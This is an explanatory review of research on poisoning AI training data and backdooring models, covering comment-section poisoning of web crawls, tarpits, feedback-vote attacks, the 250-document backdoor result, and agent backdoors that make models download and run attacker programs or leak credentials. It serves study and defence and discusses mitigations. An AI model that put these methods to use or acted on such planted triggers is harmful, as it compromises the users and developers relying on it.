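Wikipedia could copy the articles in random order, which would protect an estimated 89.5 per cent of them if the copying took 24 hours. It could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections trusted editors made in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues told Wikipedia about the problem and suggested both remedies, but do not report that it adopted either.

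Wikipedia makes up a much smaller share of training data than it once did. It supplied more than 75 per cent of the words used to train BERT, an early language model from Google, but only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus for Ai2's recent OLMo models. Nearly all the rest of Dolma 3 comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from millions of unrelated sites. Nobody moderates Common Crawl as editors moderate Wikipedia, so delaying its publication would do little to keep poisoned text out.

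### Comment sections

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a way into this much larger body of text. Many websites let visitors post comments. In a propaganda campaign on social media, one person may control many automated accounts, and Graf and colleagues imagined somebody using the same method to reach crawlers instead of human readers. The attacker does not know which pages a developer will collect, so they calculated the chance that a comment on a random page would end up in the corpus:

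P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(crawler captures the text) × P(filters keep it)

For the first term, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 edition of Common Crawl and found comment systems on 3.4 per cent of them.

For the second, they replaced real comments in stored copies of pages with their own question-and-answer pairs, averaging 37.5 words per pair. They then ran the program that extracts plain text for Dolma 3 and removes menus and other clutter. It kept 71.9 per cent of the inserted comments.

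The third term multiplies the shares of pages kept by three filters from Dolma 3. The table gives each share out of the pages that reached that filter.

| Filter | What it checks | Pages kept |
|---|---|---|
| General rules | Length, repetition, odd symbols, blocked addresses | 28.8% |
| Language | Whether the page is in English | 40.4% |
| Quality | Whether a trained classifier scores the page highly enough for its topic | 47.1% |

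Together the filters kept about 5.5 per cent of the pages. The whole calculation is therefore:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

In the research mentioned in the introduction, 250 poisoned documents were enough. An attacker who needed that many would have to make about 190,000 attempts (250 ÷ 0.0013). Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with software that posts automatically.

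Most of those attempts would fail because the page had no comment section, and an attacker could skip such pages. Using only the second and third terms, an attacker would need to comment on about 6,300 suitable pages to get 250 surviving documents, which is much less work than the headline number implies.

However, in a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429, or 23 per cent, accepted posts from people without an account. Spam filters and moderators would also delete some comments before a crawler arrived. The calculation leaves out these deletions because the researchers posted nothing on real websites. They tested automatic posting only on their own copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, with its default settings. The true chance of success is probably lower than 0.13 per cent, but nobody has measured how much lower.

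The filters offer little protection against poisoned comments because they evaluate whole pages, and a short hostile comment can enter the corpus along with a good article. The filters kept 7.2 per cent of pages with their original comments, and Graf and colleagues found no significant change in that rate when they replaced those comments with poison.

Graf and colleagues also point out that 0.13 per cent of Common Crawl's documents is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. An attacker would have to comment on every available page in the archive to affect that many documents, so the figure is more useful as the odds that a single attempt succeeds than as a forecast.

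Online advertisements failed as a way to put text on other people's pages for a training corpus to collect. Common Crawl saves a page without running the code that fetches its advertisements. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising spaces in the archive and found no text advertisements. They then loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that did run the code. Most of the advertisements appeared in separate frames that the text extractor could not read, and none of the readable text came from an advertiser.

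The researchers also tested whether poisoned comments could influence a model by training small models on web text mixed with comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, preferred the favoured company 63.7 per cent of the time when poison made up 0.001 per cent of its training tokens, compared with 52.5 per cent for a clean model. Training the model to follow instructions removed most of this effect.

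Even that low poison rate would be hard to reach with this method of attack. It amounts to about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,000 surviving comments of the length used in the filtering test. At the same survival rate, the attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments on suitable pages. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a large campaign could change a model's opinions than that a small one could.

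### Rewriting the corpus

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether this would remove the poison from pages that had already passed the filters. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to rewrite each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

It removed almost all the artificial-looking text. Strings of random characters, which could teach a model to produce nonsense, remained in 1.2 per cent of the documents. False claims that one company was better than another remained in 65.3 per cent, because they read like ordinary prose and the rewriting model kept their meaning.

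Examples meant to teach a model to answer harmful requests fell in between. The harmful answer survived rewriting in 70 per cent of cases, but its trigger survived in only 6.7 per cent. Rewriting may therefore disrupt a backdoor that depends on an unusual phrase, but it is a weak defence against propaganda.

Developers could also remove comments before filtering, or judge them apart from the article above them, as Graf and colleagues suggest. Removing them all would be simple but would throw away useful discussion. Developers could also compare copies of a page from different dates and treat newly added comments with more suspicion. Websites could help by requiring accounts and limiting how often people can post. WordPress appeared on 85 per cent of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings could have a large effect.

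### Published filters and published data

Graf and colleagues could run these tests because Ai2 publishes its filters. An attacker can run the same tests and revise a text until it passes the filters. Outsiders cannot test text against the filters of a closed pipeline in this way, although an attacker can still guess that those filters resemble the public ones.

It is uncertain how much attackers benefit from practice. Zingg and colleagues cite earlier work indicating that attackers who know how a filter works can get past it. But when Graf and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 revise hostile comments over several rounds, using the results of each test, the comments did not survive significantly more often.

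Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, got a very different result with pages from crawler tarpits, which are programs that waste a crawler's time by trapping it in an endless series of generated pages. Only 16.4 per cent of the tarpit text passed a set of public filters at first, but a trivial change in punctuation raised this to 91.9 per cent.

This is probably because a tarpit's owner controls the whole page, whereas a commenter controls only a few lines of someone else's. If a filter rejects a page because of its length or subject, a commenter can't fix that by writing a better comment, but a tarpit's owner can change whatever caused the rejection.

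Filters also have trouble catching text that looks right but is wrong. Poison Fountain is a service that gives crawlers text and computer code containing deliberate mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5 per cent of the code samples they examined from it. A public filtering pipeline for code nevertheless kept 93.6 per cent of the service's output, compared with 95 per cent of real code. The pipeline mainly checks the format, and checking whether every program works would be much harder.

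More elaborate poison can be easier to catch. Bouaziz and colleagues, in *Winter Soldier* (2025), created texts that teach a model a secret response without containing that response. They had not tried to disguise the texts, and a public quality classifier from Nvidia rated every one as low quality, so a developer who filtered with it would have removed them all. An attacker using this method must write text that is strange enough to teach the model something unusual but normal enough to pass as an ordinary page, a difficulty that plain false claims avoid.

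Publishing the corpus also helps both attackers and defenders. Attackers can see which websites it includes and target those. After the next release, they can search for their own text to check whether it was included. Researchers and website owners can search for poisoned text too and report what they find, but this helps only if they already know what to look for.

### Closed models and user feedback

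Developers of closed models crawl many of the same public pages, so a comment aimed at an open corpus could also reach theirs, even if they keep their pipelines secret. The 0.13 per cent figure may not apply to them, however, because Graf and colleagues tested only one set of filters and acknowledge that the large companies may crawl and filter differently.

Many chatbot services let users mark an answer as good or bad, and some companies also periodically train their models on these votes. A user can choose the question and the vote but cannot write the answer, which was one reason to think the practice carried little risk.

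*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this restriction. The attacker asks questions that sometimes make the model give a false answer, and votes for that answer whenever it appears. Training on these votes makes the model more likely to give the false answer, even to people who ask ordinary questions about the subject.

They first measured how much damage this kind of training could do if the attacker could write the examples directly. They trained a model with seven billion weights on 2,000 examples, 10 per cent of which were poisoned. The model then chose the false statement in 97 per cent of multiple-choice trials and gave it in 93 per cent of open-ended answers. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so an ordinary test of quality would not have revealed the attack.

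These percentages are an upper bound, because a real user cannot write the training examples. Hillel and colleagues report that the attack also worked using only questions and votes, and that a few hundred interactions were enough to teach a model invented facts, false financial news and insecure programming habits. They simulated the feedback and did not attack a commercial service.

It is hard to say how well the attack would work on a large chatbot. One vote in ten is a very large share for a single attacker on a service with millions of users. Hillel and colleagues argue that the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share, so honest votes might not dilute the attack. But this idea comes from research on pretraining, and training on votes may behave differently. A provider could also limit how much any one account contributes or have people check unusual votes before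 training.

This risk depends on how the developer collects data, whether or not it publishes the weights. A company that releases its weights can still face it if the company also runs a chatbot that collects users' votes. People who run a downloaded copy privately do not send the company any votes.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already bought expired domains to poison a dataset. In one image dataset, they found a single domain that had changed owners and now returned different pictures. A speculator had bought it and answered every request with an advertisement. They found no suspicious cases in LAION-400M, but they could inspect only a sample of the domains whose pictures had changed.

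Deliberate attempts to interfere with crawlers are better documented. Zhang and colleagues collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and followed the tools people discussed there. These included Nepenthes, a tarpit released in January 2025, and Poison Fountain, whose developer promotes it in a dedicated Reddit community.

Some output from these tools has entered public data. In Common Crawl, the researchers found 564 different documents from three web addresses that Reddit users had identified as running such tools. They also found one Nepenthes page in FineWeb, a public dataset prepared for pretraining language models.

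The presence of these 564 documents in Common Crawl does not show that they changed any model. Comparing them with the 250 that were enough in the earlier backdoor research is misleading, because those 250 all taught the same behaviour, while these tools produce many unrelated pages and mistakes. Developers also discard much of Common Crawl, so a page in the archive may never be used for training. People use tarpits mainly to waste a crawler's time and bandwidth, so a tarpit's owner may not care whether a model ever learns from the pages.

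Artists have tried to poison image models too. Nightshade, a tool from a university research group, makes small changes to a picture so that a model trained on it learns the wrong association. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 such pictures corrupted how Stable Diffusion XL, an open-weight image model, responded to a particular prompt. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, but downloads are weak evidence of how many altered pictures reached a training set. Later studies also found that protective changes of this kind become weaker if whoever trains the model adapts to them or processes the pictures first.

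Poisoning is still a small part of this opposition. It accounted for only 4.6 per cent of the actions that Zhang and colleagues identified in communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI. People more often discussed altering their pictures to protect them. Many website owners keep crawlers out, and by July 2025 more than a million customers of the internet company Cloudflare had chosen to block those that collect data for AI.

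## How much poison is needed, and whether it survives later training

Whether a larger training corpus protects a model from poisoning depends on whether an attacker must supply a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of documents. Researchers used to assume a fixed share, and one well-known pretraining experiment gave the attacker 0.1 per cent of the corpus. On this assumption large models would be hard to poison, because developers train them on more text. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If an attacker needs only a fixed number of documents, a larger corpus offers no protection and may even help the attacker, since it draws on more websites.

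### The 250-document result

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption by pretraining 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Half of them trained on about 20 tokens per weight, which earlier research had found to be an efficient use of computing power. The rest, all with 600 million or 2 billion weights, trained on about 10 or 40 tokens per weight. Across all the models, the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus and trained three models for each combination of model size, corpus size and number of poisoned documents.

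The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for random text:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token)

A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training in models of every size. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest.

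The backdoor also appeared after the models had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents, however much clean text came in between. Charts published by Anthropic, which took part in the study, show the two largest models starting to respond after 100 to 125 poisoned documents and the smallest after 150 to 250. Larger models learn more from each example, which Souly and colleagues suggest may offset the extra clean text.

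The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how well a given number of poisoned examples worked. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service.

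The number of poisoned examples needed depends on what the attacker wants the model to do. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to fine-tune a backdoor into Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The backdoor was meant to make the model secretly use a tool when running as an agent, which is a model that carries out tasks through other software, for example by running commands on a computer. No attempt succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold across these runs, so they are a weaker test of dilution than the Llama experiment, which increased it a hundredfold.

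Document length may matter too. Graf and colleagues' comments were so short that 250 of them would contain only about 3 per cent as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. If an attack requires a certain amount of poisoned text, rather than a certain number of documents, the earlier estimate of 190,000 attempts to post a comment is too low.

### Clean training after the poison

Souly and colleagues tested whether a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German survived further training, but they did not test this for the gibberish backdoor. They resumed pretraining from the halfway point of a 6.9-billion-weight version of Pythia, a family of models whose developers published the code and many checkpoints. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, they stopped adding poison and continued with clean text for at least 1,700 steps.

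The attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier training. The researchers compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule. In one case the rate at first fell faster than in another but was higher after 3,000 steps.

Souly and colleagues needed more poisoned examples when they packed many into one batch, because each was then less effective. They suspect that the model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data. A real attacker's documents would probably be spread thinly through the corpus, which is the more effective arrangement.

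### Theories of how poison scales

Two papers from September 2026 analyse poisoning in models simple enough to solve mathematically. Together they suggest when a constant number of poisoned documents might be enough, though neither derives the 250-document result.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, studied a single artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes. The attacker adds a trigger of strength α to a share π of the examples in one class and labels them as the other. (Here π is a share, not the number 3.14.) To reach a given success rate, the attacker needs a trigger whose strength grows as the share of poison shrinks:

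fixed features: α ∝ π^(−1/2)

learned features: α ∝ π^(−1/4)

A feature is a property of the input that the neuron responds to. If training cannot change the features, poison only shifts the boundary between the classes, and its effect depends on πα². If training can change them, the neuron becomes a detector for the trigger, and the effect depends on πα⁴. In a test on data modelled on pictures of handwritten digits, the attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time with learned features and 15 per cent with fixed ones, using 1 per cent poison and the same trigger in both cases.

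If the dataset grows twentyfold and the number of poisoned examples stays the same, the trigger would have to be about 4.5 times stronger with fixed features but only 2.1 times stronger with learned ones. Seddik and Seddik call this the theoretical counterpart of the finding by Souly and colleagues. Their result is only a partial explanation, because in their formula an attacker who cannot strengthen the trigger still needs to poison a constant share of the data. It also isn't clear what trigger strength would mean when the trigger is a phrase in a text.

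Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, examined how poison affects a language model's general quality. They compared poisoned models with clean ones and found that the damage approximately followed this formula:

Δ(ε) ≈ C × ε^a

Δ is the proportional increase in perplexity on clean text, and ε is the poison rate. C and a were fitted to the results, and both changed with model size and training length. The fitted values of a were not whole numbers, whereas a would normally be 2 if the damage varied smoothly with the poison rate.

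To explain this, Halder and colleagues built a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. The number q describes how quickly these examples become rarer as they become more extreme. The value of a then depends on the amount of clean data per feature the model has to learn. The last column of the table applies their formula to a corpus that grows twentyfold while the amount of poison stays the same, assuming C does not change.

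| Clean data for each feature | Exponent a | Value of a if q = 2 | Damage remaining after twentyfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few examples | q/(q + 2) | 0.5 | 22% |
| Many examples | 2 − 2/q | 1 | 5% |

A single poisoned example can dominate what a model learns about a feature with few clean examples, but its effect is diluted when there are many. In both cases, a fixed number of poisoned documents does less damage in a bigger corpus, so it should not be enough to lower a model's general quality as the corpus grows.

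A backdoor may be different because its trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text, so even a very large corpus contains few examples to correct what the model has learned about the trigger. This reasoning goes beyond what Halder and colleagues proved. If it is right, a constant number of poisoned examples should be enough when the trigger is unique, but not when ordinary text often covers the same subject.

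This only partly fits the results of Graf and colleagues, who used poison to make models prefer one company to its rival. Their poison had no trigger and concerned well-known companies, yet similar amounts had similar effects in corpora of very different sizes. About 260,000 poisoned tokens in a corpus of 2.6 billion tokens raised the preference by 9.5 percentage points in a model with 65 million weights. About 280,000 poisoned tokens in a corpus of 28 billion raised it by 11.1 points in a model with 709 million weights. The larger model may have learned more from each example.

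### A backdoor that survived the making of an agent

Producing gibberish is a crude form of sabotage, and Souly and colleagues did not post-train their pretrained models. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful backdoor and followed it through the whole process of making an agent.

They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, using the published designs of Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Each was trained on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, of which 0.1 per cent was poison, or roughly 500,000 short documents. They assumed an attacker who could add documents to the pretraining corpus but knew nothing about the model or its later training. The attacker wanted the finished agent to issue a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. Because the attacker can replace the program at any time,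 a backdoor with one fixed command could serve many purposes.

The researchers then used only clean data to train the models as agents that write commands for a computer. They fine-tuned the models on about 150,000 examples of commands, general instructions and safe answers, then trained them to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones, and finally used reinforcement learning on 200 practical tasks.

They tested two triggers in separate models. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was ordinary text, a file path containing a particular company's name. People at that company might type such a path in a normal request, so the attacker would not have to plant the trigger.

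The table gives results after all post-training, averaged over three training runs. The researchers gave the agent each request 32 times. Their headline figure is the share of requests for which the agent issued the attacker's command at least once. The single-try figure is the share of all tries in which it did so.

| Weights in the model | Ordinary text: at least once in 32 tries | Ordinary text: single try | Rare string: at least once in 32 tries | Rare string: single try |
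|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Counting one success in 32 tries can make a rare event look common. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^32

With p at 1 per cent, this is 1 − 0.99^32, or about 28 per cent.

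The successes were concentrated in certain requests. In one run of the largest model with the rare string, the agent issued the command in 3.96 per cent of tries. Only 20 per cent of requests produced the command at least once, compared with the 73 per cent expected if every request had been equally likely to trigger it.

Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-try measure because a widely used agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The single-try rate better reflects the danger of one encounter. On a single try, the attack on the largest model still succeeded about half the time with the ordinary-text trigger, but only about one time in 55 with the rare string.

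Individual training runs also varied widely around the averages. For the middle-sized model and the ordinary-text trigger, the 32-try figure ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent. These runs differed only in their random starting conditions, so an attacker who poisons a real corpus could not be sure of the result.

Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on general knowledge and on writing commands. When the test tasks did not contain the rare string, models poisoned with it issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06 per cent of tries, and clean models never issued it.

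Testing the model straight after pretraining would not have been reliable either. With the ordinary-text trigger, the largest model's 32-try figure averaged 30.2 per cent at that point and was only 1.3 per cent in one run. It rose to 92.0 per cent after fine-tuning and barely changed afterwards. Hu and colleagues explain that before the model can carry out the attack, it has to learn the format in which an agent receives requests and writes commands, and the clean fine-tuning taught it that format.

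The two triggers were tested on different types of request, which may explain part of the gap between 92.7 and 10.5 per cent. The requests with the company path asked for help setting up computers, which often involves downloading and running a program. The tests of the rare string used unrelated tasks, and the researchers had deliberately excluded requests to download or install anything. The trigger-free tests that Hu and colleagues describe also used other tasks and did not include the set-up requests with the company's name removed, so it is uncertain how often the largest model would have issued the command in response to those.

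### Stated rules and imitated conversations

All the figures in the table come from poison that states a false rule. These documents resemble manuals, forum answers or notes about software changes, and present the link between the trigger and the command as fact. Hu and colleagues also tried a method from earlier research, in which the poison imitates a conversation where a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. This method looks closer to what the attacker wants the agent to do.

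The stated rules worked far better than the imitated conversations. In the largest model, with the ordinary-text trigger, stated rules had a 32-try success rate of 92.7 per cent, compared with 3.2 per cent for imitated conversations. With the rare string, imitated conversations had almost no success.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a model learns habits from conversations but beliefs from statements. Post-training consists largely of conversations, so it can replace one habit of answering with another, but it seldom addresses the false rule. The model can therefore keep the belief and act on it when it later learns to use tools.

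This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it directly. The imitated conversations may also have failed because of their format. Developers mark the start and end of each message with special text, and the attacker does not know which markers the finished agent will use. Hu and colleagues used 32 formats and deliberately left out the right one. The stated rules did not use such markers. They also came in 50 writing styles, compared with 20 for the conversations, and this variety could have helped the model apply the rule in new situations.

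When the poison stated the rules, the largest model, after fine-tuning, responded 92.2 per cent of the time to file paths from the poison and 92.0 per cent of the time to paths it had never read. It had therefore learned to respond to the company's name in a path, not just memorised a list of paths. This is a problem for developers who filter their data, because a false statement in an ordinary-looking manual is harder to recognise than a fake conversation.

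### Smaller doses of the agent backdoor

A poison rate of 0.1 per cent is far more than 250 documents, so Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, always with stated rules. They trained only one model for each setting because of the cost. In the largest model, 2,500 documents with the rare string gave a single-try success rate of 0.07 per cent and a 32-try rate of 1.4 per cent, while 50,000 documents gave 0.04 and 0.8 per cent. The smaller dose's slightly better result is probably due to chance.

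In five runs with 250 poisoned documents, covering all three model sizes, the agent backdoor never worked after post-training. This is consistent with the result from Souly and colleagues, who planted a much simpler behaviour and did no post-training. Their documents were also longer. The documents in these five runs had about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained roughly an eighth as much text. The 2,500-document run used slightly more text than Souly and colleagues needed to make every model produce gibberish, but the agent backdoor still hardly ever worked.

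Results at the smaller doses also complicate the claim that larger models are easier to poison. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the middle-sized model reached 20.8 per cent on the 32-try measure, while the largest reached 0.8 per cent. The middle-sized model had a smaller corpus in this test, so its poison was less diluted, and one run of each model is too few to separate the effect of dilution from chance.

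### A planted preference that faded

Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with model size. They poisoned their models to prefer one company to another, then fine-tuned them on clean examples of conversation and safe behaviour. The next table shows how many percentage points the poison added to the preference when it made up 0.1 per cent of the pretraining tokens.

| Weights in the model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Share of the effect that remained |
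|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The effect was about the same in all the models before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning removed more of it from the larger ones. The size of the small effects that remained is uncertain because the test used only 20 pairs of answers for each of three pairs of companies, but the overall decline is much larger than this uncertainty.

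The trends may differ partly because the attackers planted different things. A preference between two companies affects how a model answers ordinary questions, and fine-tuning on conversations changes how it answers questions generally. A larger model may learn the new way of answering more thoroughly. The agent backdoor depends on a link between a trigger and a command. The clean post-training data did not contain that link, so little in the data would weaken it. Fine-tuning also supplied a skill that the backdoor needed, whereas the preference was already fully visible before fine-tuning.

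The variety of the poison may also matter. Graf and colleagues repeated the same 40 short questions and answers for each pair of companies, so at a poison rate of 0.1 per cent, the largest model must have been trained on each one tens of thousands of times. Hu and colleagues generated their documents from 10,000 topics in many styles. Repetition may have taught Graf's models a preference tied to particular wording, which fine-tuning could easily disturb, while variety may have taught Hu's models a more general rule.

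Graf and colleagues found that in their smallest model, poison written as plain text without speaker labels survived slightly better than poison laid out as a conversation, but in their largest model the unlabelled version left no effect. The unlabelled texts were still questions and answers, so the experiment did not test the kind of stated rule that worked for Hu and colleagues.

The model sizes in the two studies also hardly overlap. The largest model used by Graf and colleagues was smaller than the middle one used by Hu and colleagues, which could partly explain why the trends differ. The simplest test would be to plant both behaviours in the same models and give them the same post-training.

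Older evidence does not settle whether backdoors survive later training. Souly and colleagues cite one study in which a gibberish backdoor survived post-training in models with up to 7 billion weights, though the larger models had trained on unusually little text for their size. They cite another in which larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors, but its researchers added the backdoors after pretraining.

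### Poison that never contains the trigger

*Winter Soldier*, by Bouaziz and colleagues, describes a poisoning method in which neither the secret prompt nor the secret response appears in the poisoned text. A developer who suspected such a backdoor would not find it by searching the corpus for strange phrases that occur next to harmful behaviour.

The method relies on the way training changes weights. Each text pushes the weights in a particular direction, and two very different texts can push them in similar directions. The attacker uses an existing model to calculate how training on the secret prompt and response would change the weights. A program then searches for other texts that would cause a similar change:

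change caused by the poison ≈ change caused by the secret example

A model that trains on enough of these texts learns the secret response without being trained on the response itself. The calculation requires access to a model's weights, so an attacker targeting a closed model would have to run it on an open-weight model and hope the effect carries over.

The quality filter mentioned earlier caught the undisguised texts, but Souly and colleagues point out that developers cannot rule out such a backdoor just by filtering their data for it.

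### Image models

The research on Nightshade, the picture-altering tool described earlier, found that surprisingly few examples can also poison an image model. A dataset may contain billions of pictures but relatively few of any one subject, so the poisoned examples only have to counteract those few. This resembles the case in Halder and colleagues' theory where a feature has little clean data.

Developers can weaken Nightshade's changes by compressing, resizing or otherwise processing every picture before training. Artists can respond by designing changes that survive this processing, so a success rate measured against one training process may not apply to another. Text has no exact equivalent of this kind of processing.

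Associative poisoning changes how often two features appear together. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 portraits, of which 500 show people smiling and 500 show people wearing glasses. If the two features are unrelated, about 250 portraits will have both. An attacker could change the data so that 400 have both, while each total stays at 500. A model trained on the result would tend to generate smiling people who wear glasses. The same method could link an occupation with one sex, or an ethnic group with poverty.

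Each picture from such a model could look normal, and there is no trigger to find. A developer who counted smiles and glasses separately would find nothing wrong. Counting how often they appear together would expose the change, but a dataset with 1,000 labelled features has 499,500 pairs to check, and many features are correlated even without poisoning.

### What remains untested in the largest models

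The largest corpus in the 250-document experiment had 260 billion tokens. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens, which is realistic for a leading model, is about 38 times larger. The number of documents needed stayed almost constant across a similarly wide range of corpus sizes in the experiment, so it may well stay so up to 10 trillion tokens, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is unclear. Developers also often train a model on many more tokens per weight than Souly and colleagues did. The filtered models built by O'Brien and colleagues, for example, were trained on about 80 tokens per weight, while the 250-document experiment went no higher than 40, and only with the two smaller model sizes.

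Hu and colleagues expect the largest models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested, because attack success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. Results from three sizes are weak evidence for that prediction, especially since the planted preference faded faster in larger models. Commercial post-training is also longer and more varied than theirs. It often follows a midtraining stage on high-quality text, and Hu and colleagues say this stage's effect on poison is unknown.

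The agent backdoor relied on one fixed command. Hu and colleagues did not test whether poison could teach an agent to adapt its attack to the computer it is using, or to add subtle security holes to the code it writes. Such behaviour would be harder to catch than a fixed command, which developers could block by limiting what the agent may run. It may also require more poison, since Souly and colleagues leave open whether the number of poisoned documents needed grows with the complexity of the behaviour.

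None of these experiments followed poison from a public website to a finished commercial assistant. Graf and colleagues simulated the first part of that process, while Souly and colleagues and Hu and colleagues put the poison directly into the corpus. Cost is a serious obstacle to testing the rest at full scale. Pretraining a single model with 4 billion weights took Hu and colleagues four and a half days on 16 specialised processors, and a useful experiment needs several runs, some with poison and some without. Only a few companies could afford such an experiment with a model as large as the ones they sell.

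## Tampered copies, add-ons and model files on public hubs

An attacker who poisons a pretraining corpus has to wait for a developer to collect the text and train a model on it. Altering an open-weight model and uploading the copy to a model hub is quicker. It also lets the attacker choose all the training data for the change and test the result before anyone else sees it, though the attacker still has to get people to download the copy.

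Some people download altered copies because the original is too large for their computers, or because they want a version trained for a particular language or profession. Many want a model that does not refuse requests. A popular way to make one is abliteration, which means finding the internal signal associated with refusal and editing the weights to suppress it. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names. Individuals uploaded most of these models, and some have millions of downloads.

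### From the developer's upload to the user's computer

The developer uploads the original weights with a few files that other software uses to run them. Other people convert the weights to a different format, compress them to run on smaller computers, fine-tune them, or merge several models into one. Some publish only an adapter, a small file of extra weights that users load alongside the original. Any of these people may start from somebody else's altered copy, and the user may know only who uploaded the last copy.

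| Step | What an attacker can change | What a user might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Original upload | The weights and every file that comes with them | An unfamiliar account or an implausible file size |
| Conversion to another format | The weights, or the instructions stored with them | Usually nothing |
| Compression | The weights, or how they behave after rounding | Slightly worse answers, which users expect anyway |
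| Fine-tuning | The training data or the finished weights | Little, because the copy is supposed to behave differently |
| Merging | One of the models that go into the mixture | Odd behaviour that none of the separate models had |
| Adapter | The extra weights | A difference when the adapter is switched off |
| Download | The file that a familiar name or link leads to | A hash that does not match, if the developer published one |

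Users can check an exact copy of the developer's file for tampering by comparing its hash with the original's, but this doesn't work for a converted or fine-tuned copy, which is supposed to differ from the original. The hash of such a copy can only confirm that the user received what the uploader intended to send.

Security writers disagree about the underlying problem. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that nobody can yet reliably detect tampering by inspecting a model, even when its weights are public. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that the inability to read weights matters less than the lack of evidence about where a model came from, how it was trained and whether it was changed afterwards. Both call for better provenance. The reply is more convincing for exact copies of a well-known developer's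 release than for a stranger's fine-tuned version, because the stranger would have to supply much of the evidence.

Altered weights and malicious files also need different checks. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes malware hidden in model files, which can run as soon as somebody loads the model. Ordinary malware scanners are the first defence against it, but a backdoor in the weights contains no malicious program for them to find, because the harm comes from what the model writes or does.

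### A coding agent that gave away credentials

In October 2026 the security company ProjectDiscovery published *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, a test of how cheaply it could put a backdoor into a model that controls a coding agent. The researchers connected an altered copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to Codex CLI, an OpenAI program that lets a model read files and run commands on a user's computer.

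They fine-tuned the model on 625 examples, each pairing a request with a command. In 125 of these, they added a trigger phrase to the request and replaced the correct command with one that downloaded and ran a program. They also included the command tool in normal examples so that the model would respond to the phrase and not just to the presence of the tool. Training took about two and a half hours on one rented processor and cost about $8, and the whole project cost less than $50.

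When the trigger appeared, the model made Codex run a program that sent the project's stored credentials to a server the researchers controlled. The model contained only the program's address, so an attacker could change what the program did months later without modifying the model again, as with the pretraining backdoor built by Hu and colleagues.

The researchers tested 50 new requests with the trigger and 50 without it. The model issued the malicious command every time the trigger was present and chose the correct tool every time it was absent. But with only 50 normal requests tested, the backdoor could still activate on up to about 6 per cent of requests without the trigger, at 95 per cent confidence. A longer test might have revealed it by accident.

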